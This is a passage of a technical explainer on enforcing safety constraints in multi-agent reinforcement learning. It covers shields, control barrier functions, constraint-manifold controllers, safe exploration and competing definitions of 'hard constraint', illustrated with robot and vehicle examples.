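The safety theorem for Sauté RL assumes that some policy has a finite value. Sootla and colleagues mention Gaussian transitions as an example that satisfies their technical assumptions, but if such noise can exhaust the budget under every policy, no policy has a finite value and the theorem doesn't apply. The finite penalty used in training still favours policies that overspend less often and for less time, which produces a low rate of violations.

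One response is to change the problem to exclude unsolvable cases. For this reason, Sootla and colleagues fixed the positions of the hazards in their Safety Gym tasks instead of placing them at random. A designer can also restrict the starting states, for example by never starting two cars too close together to stop in time.

Another response is to assume that the noise is bounded, so that a finite safety margin is enough. If the noise is actually Gaussian and the designer sets the bound at five standard deviations, a single draw has about a 0.00006% chance of exceeding it. Over a million independent steps, the chance that at least one draw does is about 44%.

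If no credible bound exists, the designer has to tolerate some violations, through a chance constraint or a positive allowance like the 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues use. This makes the tolerated probability an explicit number that others can examine. Assuming a bound anyway leaves the same risk in the cases that the assumption excludes.

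## Can a limit hold while agents learn, and whatever other agents do?

Even when the noise is bounded and some policy keeps within the limit on every trajectory, the agents still have to find that policy, and they may cause a lot of damage while they search. A designer may also control only some of the agents. For example, a delivery robot shares the pavement with other companies' robots, which nobody has trained to respect its limits. A method therefore also needs to prevent violations during learning, and to do so without relying on other agents to behave well.

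Kushwaha and colleagues note that limits on every step are difficult for learning algorithms, so designers often enforce these limits with an external mechanism that filters the agents' actions.

### How a shield works

A *shield* is a filter of this kind. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to use one. In *post-shielding*, the agent picks an action, and the shield replaces that action if it is unsafe. In *pre-shielding*, the shield restricts the agent's choices before the agent picks.

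ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to several agents. Their *central shield* is a single component that sees the state and every agent's proposed action. Building and running it takes four steps:

1. The designer writes a coarse model of how joint actions can change whatever matters for safety. For a team of rescue robots, low-resolution satellite images of the terrain may be enough.
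2. The designer states the rule in a formal logic, for example "never enter an unsafe state".
3. An algorithm computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agents can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
4. At every step, the shield lets a joint action through if it keeps the system inside the winning region. Otherwise it substitutes one that does.

The third step starts from all the states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those that offer no safe way to continue:

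$$W_0=S_{\text{safe}},\qquad W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \text{some }\mathbf{a}\text{ leads only to states in }W_k\}.$$

Once the set stops shrinking, it is the winning region. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 4 squares per step and can reduce its speed by 1 before each move. It needs $3+2+1=6$ free squares to stop. With only 5, it hasn't crashed yet, but a crash is unavoidable, so the algorithm removes that state.

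ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the shield with a blue and an orange robot in a corridor of six squares. Each robot can move left, move right or stay. It earns 10 for reaching either end and loses 1 for a collision. When blue is directly to the left of orange, three joint actions (listed with blue's action first) cause a collision: (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay). If the robots propose (stay, left), the shield executes (stay, stay) and gives orange a penalty of 1, which helps it learn not to propose that move again.

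The shield has to change as few agents' actions as possible, but this rule doesn't always determine which agent gives way. If the robots propose (right, left), the shield can avoid a collision by changing either robot's action, which gives (left, left) or (right, right). The robot whose action is changed then has to go backwards.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a robot that walks into an end wall stays where it is, but the model tracks only the distance between the robots. With blue in square 5 and orange in square 6, next to the wall, the model predicts that (right, right) keeps them one square apart. The shield therefore allows the action, but the wall blocks orange and blue runs into orange.

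ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on six problems with two learning algorithms. The shields kept the agents safe throughout learning without making the learned policies worse, whereas penalties in the reward alone did not prevent collisions. Simulated tasks like these favour shields because the designer can write down an accurate model.

### Cutting joint permissions into separate ones

The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in every state. The agents also have to send their proposed actions to one place and wait for an answer. The alternative is to give each agent $i$ its own shield with a list of permitted actions $A_i(s)$ for each state $s$.

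If agents choose from their lists independently, any combination can occur, so all of them must be safe:

$$A_1(s)\times A_2(s)\times\cdots\times A_n(s)\subseteq A_{\text{safe}}(s),$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe joint actions. Product policies face the same restriction under an almost-sure limit. In the two-agent game, a central shield can permit all three joint actions that avoid a collision, while separate lists must deny action 2 to one agent altogether.

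The loss grows with the number of agents. If ten cars meet at a junction where at most one may go, there are 11 safe joint actions, one in which every car waits and ten in which exactly one car goes. With separate lists, only one car can have permission to go, which leaves 2 of the 11.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to derive the lists from a central shield. The procedure starts with one joint action known to be safe. It then adds actions to each agent's list, but only if every resulting combination is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state. The second condition matters when permissions change over time. For example, cars can use a common clock to take turns only if they can all see it.

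These restrictions need not reduce reward much. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) found in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents with decentralised shields performed comparably to agents with a central shield in several tasks. Melcer (2024) reports on a research poster that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one where agents have momentum, while unshielded agents had thousands during training.

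A shield is also limited by what the agents can observe. According to *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information, which most real tasks don't allow. If a car can't tell whether another car is behind a parked lorry, its shield can permit only actions that are safe in both cases.

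An agent can keep more of its options if it can rely on promises from other agents. For example, a car in a queue can follow more closely if the car ahead promises not to brake harder than a stated rate. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) develops this approach and gives a learning method for agents whose dependencies contain no cycles. A queue meets this condition because the car in front needs no promise from the car behind. A junction creates a cycle because each car's safety depends on the other car waiting.

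In the contract-based method, the agents instead learn which of several *contracts* to use. A contract is a set of mutual promises that a designer has already verified as safe. At the junction, one contract might let the first car go while the second waits, and another might do the reverse. The agents can then look for the contract with the higher reward, and every contract they choose is safe.

### Control barrier functions

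The shields above work with a finite list of states. For robots with continuous positions and speeds, a *control barrier function* serves a similar purpose. It is a function $b(s)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits only those controls $u$ for which

$$\dot b(s,u)\ge-\alpha\,b(s),$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A system may therefore approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Solving the inequality gives $b(t)\ge b(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts inside the safe region never reaches the edge.

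Suppose $b$ is a robot's distance from a wall and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If the agent proposes to go faster, the filter replaces its control with the nearest permitted one. With several limits, the filter usually has to solve a small optimisation problem, a *quadratic program*, at every step to find that control.

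As with the winning region, every safe state must have a permitted control. Distance alone works as $b$ for a robot that can change speed instantly. A robot travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at only 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so $b$ must subtract the braking distance.

Two robots approaching each other face the same problem as agents with separate shields. If they are 10 metres apart, the condition limits the sum of their speeds to 5 metres per second. Without communication, each might be limited to half of that, 2.5 metres per second. A robot must then stay within 2.5 even when the other is parked and 5 would be safe.

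### Staying on a constraint manifold

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, avoid the quadratic program. For each limit $h(s)\le0$, they add a variable $\mu\ge0$ that represents the remaining margin, and require

$$c=h(s)+\mu=0.$$

The points that satisfy this equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. Everywhere on it, $h=-\mu\le0$, so the limit holds.

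A controller keeps each robot on the surface. The quantity $c$ changes at the rate $\dot c=\psi+J\mathbf{u}$. Here $\mathbf{u}$ contains the robot's control and the rate of change of the margin variable, suitably scaled, and $J$ describes their effect. The drift $\psi$ collects everything the robot doesn't control, including the motion of other robots. The controller chooses

$$\mathbf{u}=-J^{\dagger}\psi-\kappa J^{\dagger}c+B\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{ref}}.$$

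The first term cancels the drift, and the second pulls the system back to the surface if it has strayed. The third carries out the robot's task using only movements along the surface, for which $JB=0$. If $J$ has full row rank, its pseudoinverse $J^\dagger$ satisfies $JJ^\dagger=I$, and substituting the controller into the rate equation leaves

$$\dot c=-\kappa c.$$

A robot that starts with $c=0$ stays there, and any small error dies away exponentially.

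A learned planner chooses a nearby target for each robot every eight steps, and the controller steers towards it. Only the planner learns, so the controller protects the robots from the first training episode. Guo and colleagues prove that if all robots start on their surfaces and run the controller, the group stays safe indefinitely. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each robot's control affects only its own motion, and a control that satisfies the equation always exists within the robot's physical limits.
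- Each robot observes the positions and velocities of its neighbours.
- A robot is never at more limits at once than it has directions of control. In the plane, that means at most two.
- Time is continuous, so the controller can react at every instant.

The assumption about observation is too weak for robots that control their acceleration. The required distance grows with the closing speed, so the drift depends on the neighbour's acceleration as well as its position and velocity. A robot can't observe an acceleration that its neighbour is choosing at the same moment. If its estimate of the drift is wrong by a constant $e$, the equation becomes $\dot c=-\kappa c+e$, and $c$ settles at $e/\kappa$ instead of zero. The robots can then exceed the limit by up to that amount.

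In six simulated navigation tasks, between 98.6% and 99.9% of robots stayed safe for a whole episode. The task with the lowest rate had three robots per episode, so between 1.4% and 4.3% of its episodes contained a violation, depending on how often robots failed together. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations to finite time steps, limits that cover only the nearest neighbours, too many active limits at once, and errors in estimating neighbours' states.

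Policies trained with this method on three robots and three obstacles remained almost perfectly safe with up to 21 robots or obstacles. Training took an estimated 9.4 hours, compared with 136.8 hours for a barrier function that requires solving a quadratic program at every step.

### Safe but stuck

Agents can satisfy a rule such as "never collide" by never moving. In the corridor, suppose each robot's goal lies behind the other robot. They have no room to pass, so a shield can at best keep them apart forever. In a wider space, a safe route may exist, but the shield may still prevent the agents from finding it.

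ElSayed-Aly and colleagues handle more agents than a single central shield can by using several *factored shields*, each responsible for part of the state space and the agents currently in it. Agents join and leave shields as they move, but *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that they get stuck at the borders, because the shields on the two sides don't share information and so reject safe moves. The paper proposes *dynamic shielding*, in which shields merge and split as the situation changes, so that agents that need to coordinate can share a shield.

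Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with their controller. When paired with a simple rule that drives each robot straight towards its goal, the controller kept at least 96.9% of robots safe on every task, but many got stuck or took poor routes. The table shows the percentage that stayed safe and reached their goals.

| Task | Controller with simple rule | Controller with learned planner |
|---|---|---|
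| LidarSpread | 49.2 | 87.3 |
| LidarLine | 48.2 | 85.8 |
| LidarTarget | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| LidarBicycle | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| LinearDrone | 42.9 | 93.7 |
| CrazyFlie | 94.9 | 99.2 |

The planner helps much more in LidarSpread, where the robots can divide the goals among themselves, than in LidarTarget and LidarBicycle, where each robot has a fixed goal. The gains may be smaller in those two tasks because a planner has fewer ways to avoid a stand-off when robots can't swap goals.

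### Learning from a policy that already complies

Filters require a model of what is dangerous. Agents can also start from a joint policy known to meet the limit and improve it without ever leaving the feasible set. Alatur and colleagues take this approach, with agents taking turns solving a single-agent problem.

In each round, every agent works out its best feasible policy while the others keep theirs fixed. Only the agent with the largest gain then changes its policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon/2$ by its own calculation, so the result is an equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon$. It must stop, because every change raises the potential function by more than $\varepsilon/2$ and that function is bounded. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, it needs at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds.

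The starting policy affects which policy the agents end up with. In the two-agent game, agents that start at "always (1,1)" stay there, earning 3 without collisions. Suppose instead that they start with agent 1 always picking action 2 and agent 2 picking it half the time. They also earn 3, and neither agent can improve on this within the limit, so the algorithm stops immediately and the agents collide in half of all games.

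For agents that have to learn how the environment behaves, Alatur and colleagues give two bounds on the number of samples. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a smaller term, they are

$$\frac{n|S|H^8\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n|S|^2H^{10}\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^5c^2},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ the number of actions of agent $i$. The first bound assumes a simulator that can sample any state and joint action. The second is for agents that can only run policies and observe what happens, and that must stay within the limit as they do so. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32.

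The margins $\zeta$ and $c$ describe how far below the limit each agent can bring the cost. For safe exploration, whatever feasible policy the others follow, each agent must also have access to a policy that leaves the margin $c$. With a single limit, the agents can find a feasible starting policy by treating cost minimisation as an ordinary cooperative problem, but with several limits this may be hard.

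With high probability, every policy used during safe exploration keeps its *expected* cost within the limit, but collisions can still occur. In a grid-world experiment where the agents knew the environment in advance, they started with no collisions and ended up with as many as the limit allowed.

In each round, an agent's solution must stay within the limit, because exceeding it even slightly may leave the algorithm stuck at a policy that is neither feasible nor an equilibrium.

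Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, let all agents update at once without communicating. Their method covers potential games without changing states. Each agent follows the gradient of its own reward plus a *log barrier*, a term that falls to $-\infty$ as the cost approaches the limit. For the two-agent game, this means maximising

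$$R(p,q)+\eta\log\big(\tfrac12-pq\big),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of action 2 and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The step size shrinks with the remaining margin, so that at least half the margin is left after each joint update.

The barrier acts like a penalty of $\eta/(\tfrac12-pq)$ on collisions, which rises as soon as the margin shrinks. This makes the best independent policy a stable equilibrium, whereas it was unstable under a fixed penalty. If $\eta=0.01$ and both agents start by picking action 2 half the time, they settle at a collision probability of about 49.4% and a reward of 3.08, close to the best possible 3.09. If both start by picking it 10% of the time, they drift to action 1 and stop colliding.

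Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an approximate equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ appears within a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. The proof requires exact gradients and a starting point that strictly satisfies the limit. Finding a feasible point can be NP-hard even with two players, so the designer has to supply the starting point. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave noisy gradients and Markov games to future work.

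The meaning of "feasible" depends on the game. When agents choose actions at random, as in the two-agent game, the barrier limits an expected cost. In a five-player routing game, Jordan and Kamgarpour instead limit the traffic on two links. Each update in that game sets actual traffic flows, so the limits hold in every round of learning, not just on average.

### Learning without a safe starting point

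If the agents have neither a model nor a safe policy, some violations are unavoidable. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, make this point about a single agent that knows nothing about its environment at first. They therefore bound the total violation during learning. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, it is

$$C(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(c(s_h^k)-\tau\big)_+,$$

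where $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$, $c$ is its cost and $\tau$ is the threshold for a safe state. Safe steps can't offset unsafe ones, and the sum covers states that the agent actually visits, with no average over trajectories.

Their algorithm works like a shield that learns its own model. It treats every action as safe at first and records which states follow which actions. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states that appear unsafe and rules out actions that could lead to them, including actions that lead to a state with no safe action. As the records improve, the agent avoids more of the unsafe states.

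With high probability, the total violation grows no faster than about $\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $T=KH$ is the number of steps, plus a term that depends on $T$ only through logarithms. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{ST}$ in general. Ignoring constants, the $\sqrt{ST}$ term is 10,000 for 100 states and a million steps, or an average violation of 0.01 per step. After 100 million steps, the average falls to 0.001.

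If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap $g$, the bound improves to about

$$\frac{S}{g}+S^2AH^2,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total then stops growing however long learning continues. The second term has a simple interpretation. There are at most $S^2AH$ combinations of state, action, next state and step, and each unexpected transition can spoil at most the $H$ steps of one episode.

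A learned shield faces the same difficulty, because without prior knowledge it can't rule out harm before it has learned what is harmful. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, describes such a shield for cooperative agents that all observe the full state. It needs neither a model nor a safety rule specified in advance.

### When one agent is not covered

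The methods ask different things of the other agents.

| Method | What the designer provides | Where learning starts | What the other agents must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | A model that includes every dangerous transition | A state in the winning region | Accept the shield's replacements |
| Decentralised shields (Melcer and colleagues) | A model and observations that identify the shield's state | A state in the winning region | Keep to their own permissions |
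| Manifold controller (Guo and colleagues) | Equations of motion and accurate sensing | A safe state for every robot | Run the same controller |
| Safe exploration (Alatur and colleagues) | Rewards and costs | A feasible policy | Keep their policies fixed during another agent's turn |
| Log barrier (Jordan and Kamgarpour) | Exact gradients and constraint values | A strictly feasible joint policy | Use the prescribed step sizes |
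| Step-wise bound (Xiong and colleagues) | A noisy cost signal | A state from which safety is possible | Nothing, because there is only one agent |

A designer can account for an agent that follows its own rules only by treating it as part of the environment. The winning region then contains only the states from which the agents the shield controls can stay safe whatever that agent does. In the corridor, if the shield controls both robots, all 30 ways to place them in different squares are safe because the robots can stay put. If it controls only blue, none of the 30 is safe over an unlimited time, because blue can't get past orange, and orange can keep moving towards blue until they collide.

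The two-agent game is less extreme, because the covered agent can keep the expected-cost limit on its own by picking action 2 at most half the time. A policy fitted to the other agent's current behaviour can break the limit when that behaviour changes. Suppose agent 1 picks action 2 with probability 80%, and agent 2 picks it with probability 62.5%, the most the limit then allows. If agent 1 switches to always picking action 2, the collision probability rises from the 50% limit to 62.5%.

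The manifold controller's safety distance may be too short if another robot doesn't brake. Guo and colleagues calculate the distance for a pair of robots by assuming that both brake. If two robots approach each other at 5 metres per second each and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, this gives 5 metres plus a fixed margin. If one robot keeps going, the other needs 10 metres to brake to a stop and then reverse until it matches the oncoming robot's speed. The controller may then require an acceleration that the robot can't produce, and the proof no longer applies.

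Xiong and colleagues extend their framework to zero-sum Markov games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an action is safe only if it is safe against every possible reply. A learner that considers only the transitions it has seen cannot foresee a harmful move the opponent has not yet made, and the opponent can withhold such a move indefinitely.

A designer can avoid this extreme caution by assuming limits on what an uncovered agent will do, for example that an oncoming car won't accelerate towards a stationary one. This assumption works like the promises between shielded agents, but no shield enforces it. If the driver accelerates anyway, the covered car may already be in a state from which it can't avoid a crash.

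## What should “hard constraint” mean?

Researchers would disagree about whether that car ever had a hard constraint. Some would say it did, because the designer wrote the limit into the problem as a condition instead of a penalty. Others would say it didn't, because the limit held only while the other driver behaved as the designer assumed. "Hard constraint" has at least four meanings in the literature, and a method that satisfies one may fail the others.

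### Four uses of one term

In optimisation, a hard constraint is a condition that every solution must meet, however much reward breaking it would bring. The optimiser may break a soft constraint, but it incurs a penalty. These definitions don't specify what the condition bounds, so even a limit on expected cost can be hard. Kushwaha and colleagues use the term this way in their survey when they contrast constrained problems, which treat costs as hard constraints, with methods that subtract a weighted cost from the reward. Elsewhere in the survey, they use "hard" for limits that must hold at every step, a requirement that an expected-cost limit need not meet.

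Other papers, including *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), classify the expected-cost limit as soft. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements in three levels. The highest level contains hard constraints, which the system satisfies at all times, and the middle level contains constraints that it satisfies with a stated probability. The lowest level covers designs that only encourage safety, including expected-cost limits and ordinary penalties.

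A second use makes timing the defining feature. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, require

$$c_h(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\le\bar c$$

at every step $h$ of every learning episode, so a safe step can't make up for an unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also defines the constraint as strict compliance at each moment, but then refers to policies with "minimal hard violations", which implies that a few may occur. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a hard constraint is one that the method actively enforces during training, by changing the agent's actions where necessary.

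A third use equates "hard" with "probability one", which makes an almost-sure constraint hard. Brunke and colleagues write their middle level as $\Pr(c\le0)\ge p$ and note that it equals the hard constraint at $p=1$. Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, say instead that a condition that holds only almost surely is not a hard constraint. They study how to construct a controller automatically from formal rules. In their work, a hard rule must hold even when an adversary chooses the controller's inputs, while a soft goal, such as reading few sensors, only has to be met well on average when the inputs are random.

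Robust control also defines safety without using probabilities. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) define robust safety as staying within a safe set for all admissible disturbances, where a disturbance can take any value in a stated bounded range. They present the expected-cost limit as an alternative to hard constraint satisfaction.

Some researchers even apply the term to a bound on a probability. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) aims to satisfy "hard safety chance constraints", which are firm bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe region.

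### Surely and almost surely

A coin toss illustrates the disagreement over probability one. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the agent is required to stop eventually. The chance of $N$ tails in a row is $2^{-N}$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows, so the agent stops with probability one. But an endless run of tails is possible, so the agent meets the requirement *almost surely* but not *surely*.

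Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, use a game of this kind to show that the stricter requirement can rule out an optimal policy. The agent earns 1 if heads ever comes up and 0 otherwise, and it must stop on every possible run, including runs with probability zero. It must therefore give up after some number $N$ of tails, which earns it $1-2^{-N}$ on average. A larger $N$ always earns more, so no policy is optimal. If the agent only had to stop almost surely, it could toss until heads and earn exactly 1 on average.

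For a rule such as "do not disable another agent", the difference usually disappears. An agent breaks that rule at some definite step $t$. With finitely many states and actions, the probability of the run up to that point is

$$P(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\pi(\mathbf{a}_k\mid s_k)\,P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,\mathbf{a}_k),$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of each transition. This is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. If the probability of a violation is zero, no possible run contains one. The difference remains for rules that only an endless run can break, such as "eventually switch the other agent back on", and for continuous noise, where every single value has probability zero.

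With several agents, the source of the randomness also matters. If another agent chooses between heads and tails, it can choose tails every time, so the run that had probability zero under random tosses can happen. In the game by Yamauchi and Tei, an opponent decides at each attempt whether to toss the coin or let the agent succeed. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds is sure to stop if the opponent always lets it succeed, because its first attempt works, but it stops only almost surely if the opponent tosses the coin. A claim that a policy is sure to keep a rule is therefore incomplete without the set of opponents it covers.

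### Six tests

A designer can avoid arguing about the term by asking six questions about any proposed limit:

1. What quantity does it bound?
2. Over what does it average?
3. Does it apply during training?
4. Does it depend on how other agents behave?
5. What model does it rely on?
6. Can enough reward ever buy a violation?

What a constraint limits matters, because a limit can be exact and still allow harm. A "hard" chance constraint sets a firm ceiling on the probability of a violation, so it permits violations as long as their probability stays below that ceiling. Even the strictest limit fails if it bounds the wrong thing. A robot that may never touch another robot can still disable it by parking in front of its charger. Brunke and colleagues note that designers often mix levels of safety, typically with hard limits on control inputs and sometimes softer ones on the system's state. A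 hard limit on motor power, for example, doesn't determine where the robot goes.

The case for asking about averages is that a limit can look stricter than it is. Wachi and colleagues list one that applies separately to every step $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h)]\le\xi_h.$$

This constraint prevents a low cost at one step from offsetting a high cost at another but, like the stepwise limits of Li and colleagues, it still averages over trajectories. Averaging isn't always a defect, since a limit on the average is right for an electricity bill. This test should therefore identify the average but not decide whether it suits the harm.

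One can argue that a hard constraint should also apply during training, because a robot that another robot disables during training is just as broken as one disabled later. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its field as providing hard guarantees during both learning and deployment. But a collision in a simulator harms nobody. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft penalties during training with hard filters when the agent acts.

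Requiring a hard constraint to hold during training also excludes any learner that starts with no knowledge, because such a learner can't avoid every violation, as Xiong and colleagues pointed out. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the algorithm is given a set of safe states and actions at the start, along with the states each action can lead to. A reasonable compromise is to require the constraint to hold during training whenever training takes place in the environment that the limit is meant to protect.

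Dependence on other agents needs its own test because an agent can become unsafe without changing its policy when a partner learns something new. A guarantee that holds for all possible behaviour by other agents may be impossible, as it was for the blue robot in the corridor. Drivers also assume that oncoming cars will stay in their lane, and few people would call traffic rules soft for that reason. A useful answer states which behaviour by other agents the guarantee covers, such as acceleration up to a given maximum.

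Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. They describe *tube-based* control, in which a controller keeps the true state within a known distance of a planned path, and the planner keeps the path at least that far inside the safe region. For example, if gusts within the assumed range can push a drone at most half a metre off course, a path half a metre inside the safe region is enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover stronger gusts.

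This test can separate hard limits from soft ones even though every guarantee relies on some model, because some guarantees need far less of the model to be right. In an example by Castellano and colleagues, an agent earns reward and may cause damage each time it goes left. If each move causes damage with probability $q$, the best state-based policy under an expected-damage limit of $c$ goes left with probability $c/(q+c)$, or $c/q$ times on average. If the limit is 5 and the designer believes that $q=0.6$, the agent goes left about 8.3 times on average. If every move in fact causes damage, the average damage is also 8.3, two-thirds above the limit. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the agent counts the damage that has occurred and stops at 5, whatever the value of $q$.

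The last test is whether a large enough reward can justify a violation. It can if violations only incur a penalty, but not if avoiding them takes priority over reward. The strongest objection is that a penalty can lead to the same behaviour as a priority. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems a linear penalty with a large enough weight is *exact*, meaning it gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the constraint can be satisfied. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest encoding a limit that applies at every step as a move to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty.

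However, the penalty weight needed to prevent violations depends on the reward. Suppose a vehicle is penalised 10 for each kilometre per hour above the speed limit. It drives exactly at the limit if each extra kilometre per hour is worth 8, but speeds if the value rises to 12. A designer applying this test therefore has to raise the reward and see whether violations appear, because behaviour at the current reward can't distinguish the two designs.

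### What a bargain can buy

The difference between penalising violations of a constraint and giving the constraint priority matters when agents bargain, because they look for the plan that is worth most to them. Suppose two warehouse robots with different owners negotiate how to run each shift, and neither may disable the other. The upper layer of the design is the negotiation, and the lower layer enforces the limit on interference. The robots can make binding agreements and compensate each other, so they choose the plan with the highest total reward and then divide that reward. They act as one optimiser, so there is no duality gap.

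In some plans, one robot disables the other for a shift to have the loading bay to itself, and compensates the other's owner. The *bargaining gain* is how much such a plan adds to the total reward, compared with the best plan without interference. The cost is 1 for a shift in which one robot disables the other and 0 otherwise. Half of the shifts are in the morning and half in the evening. The last three columns show the average number of disablings per shift under three designs.

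| Morning gain | Evening gain | Fixed price of 50 | Expected-cost limit of 0.1 | Interfering actions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 0.1, all in the evening | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.5, all in the evening | 0.1, all in the evening | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 1, in every shift | 0.1, all in the morning | 0 |

With a fixed penalty of 50, the robots interfere in every shift where the gain exceeds 50, and nothing limits how often that happens. A designer who knows that no gain can exceed 50 could rely on this penalty, but new goods or new customers may raise the gains.

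Under the expected-cost limit, the robots interfere as much as the limit allows, and they do so where the gain is largest. In the last row, higher gains move the disablings from the evening to the morning, but the total stays at one in ten shifts. The total doesn't change because the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum rises with the gain, from 40 to 60 to 100 across the three rows, so a larger gain doesn't lead to more interference. The limit still permits some interference, and the size of the gain determines which robot is affected and when.

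That result applies at the optimum, and a learning algorithm may take a long time to get there. Suppose the multiplier is 60, as in the second row, when the morning gain jumps from 20 to 100. The robots now interfere every morning, which is 0.5 disablings per shift. With a step size of 0.2 and one update per shift, the multiplier rises by $0.2\times(0.5-0.1)=0.08$ per shift on average, so it takes about 500 shifts to reach 100. About 250 disablings occur in that time, while the limit allows 50. If the developer freezes the multiplier when training ends, it becomes a fixed penalty, and the robots can interfere without limit if the gains later rise above it.

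If the designer removes every interfering joint action before the negotiation starts, the robots can't agree on such a plan, however large the gain. The designer must also remove interfering actions from what the robots can do if the negotiation fails. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 in total and each robot gets nothing without one, so they split it 5 and 5. If the first robot can credibly threaten to disable the second when they don't agree, failure might instead leave the first with 4 and the second with −4. Splitting the gain from agreeing equally still adds 5 to each, so the first robot now gets 9 and the second gets 1. The expected cost is zero because no robot disables another, but the threat has moved 4 units of reward from the second robot to the first.

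Removing interfering actions also requires a complete list of them. If the designer leaves out blocking a charger, the robots can still negotiate over it, and a larger gain gives them more reason to find such omissions. The priority then covers only the listed forms of interference, and a large enough reward can still outweigh the others.

### The case against strictness

A designer may have good reasons not to require that a constraint always hold. Schoellig and colleagues say that strict satisfaction can be infeasible or excessively conservative under uncertainty, and *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* calls hard constraints inadequate in random environments, where the probability of a violation can rarely be zero. Unbounded noise is one cause, and the structure of the model can be another. In one standard model for large problems, every state can eventually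 lead to every other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe states, and Shi and colleagues had to choose a different model.

An optimiser that can't satisfy its hard constraints also gives no guidance on what to do instead. A car that can't avoid touching the vehicle ahead should still brake as hard as possible. Soft constraints handle this case by adding a *slack variable* $\varepsilon\ge0$, the permitted amount of violation. In the notation of Schoellig and colleagues, the constraint $g(x,u)\le0$ on state $x$ and control $u$ becomes

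$$g(x,u)\le\varepsilon,$$

and the optimiser pays a penalty that grows with $\varepsilon$. If the penalty is exact, violations occur only when no solution satisfies the original constraint. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* describes a control barrier filter with slack as a hybrid, hard when a safe control exists and soft otherwise.

Strict limits can also leave agents unable to do useful work, as when shielded robots block each other forever. Almagor and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which waiting costs an agent 1 per step but the agent must be sure to keep returning to certain states. Any strategy with finite memory, the only kind a real machine can run, has a long-run average cost of 10, whereas one with unlimited memory can get as close to 1 as desired. In other cases, the forbidden action may be the right one. A robot that must never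 disable another can't switch off one that is about to fall on a person.

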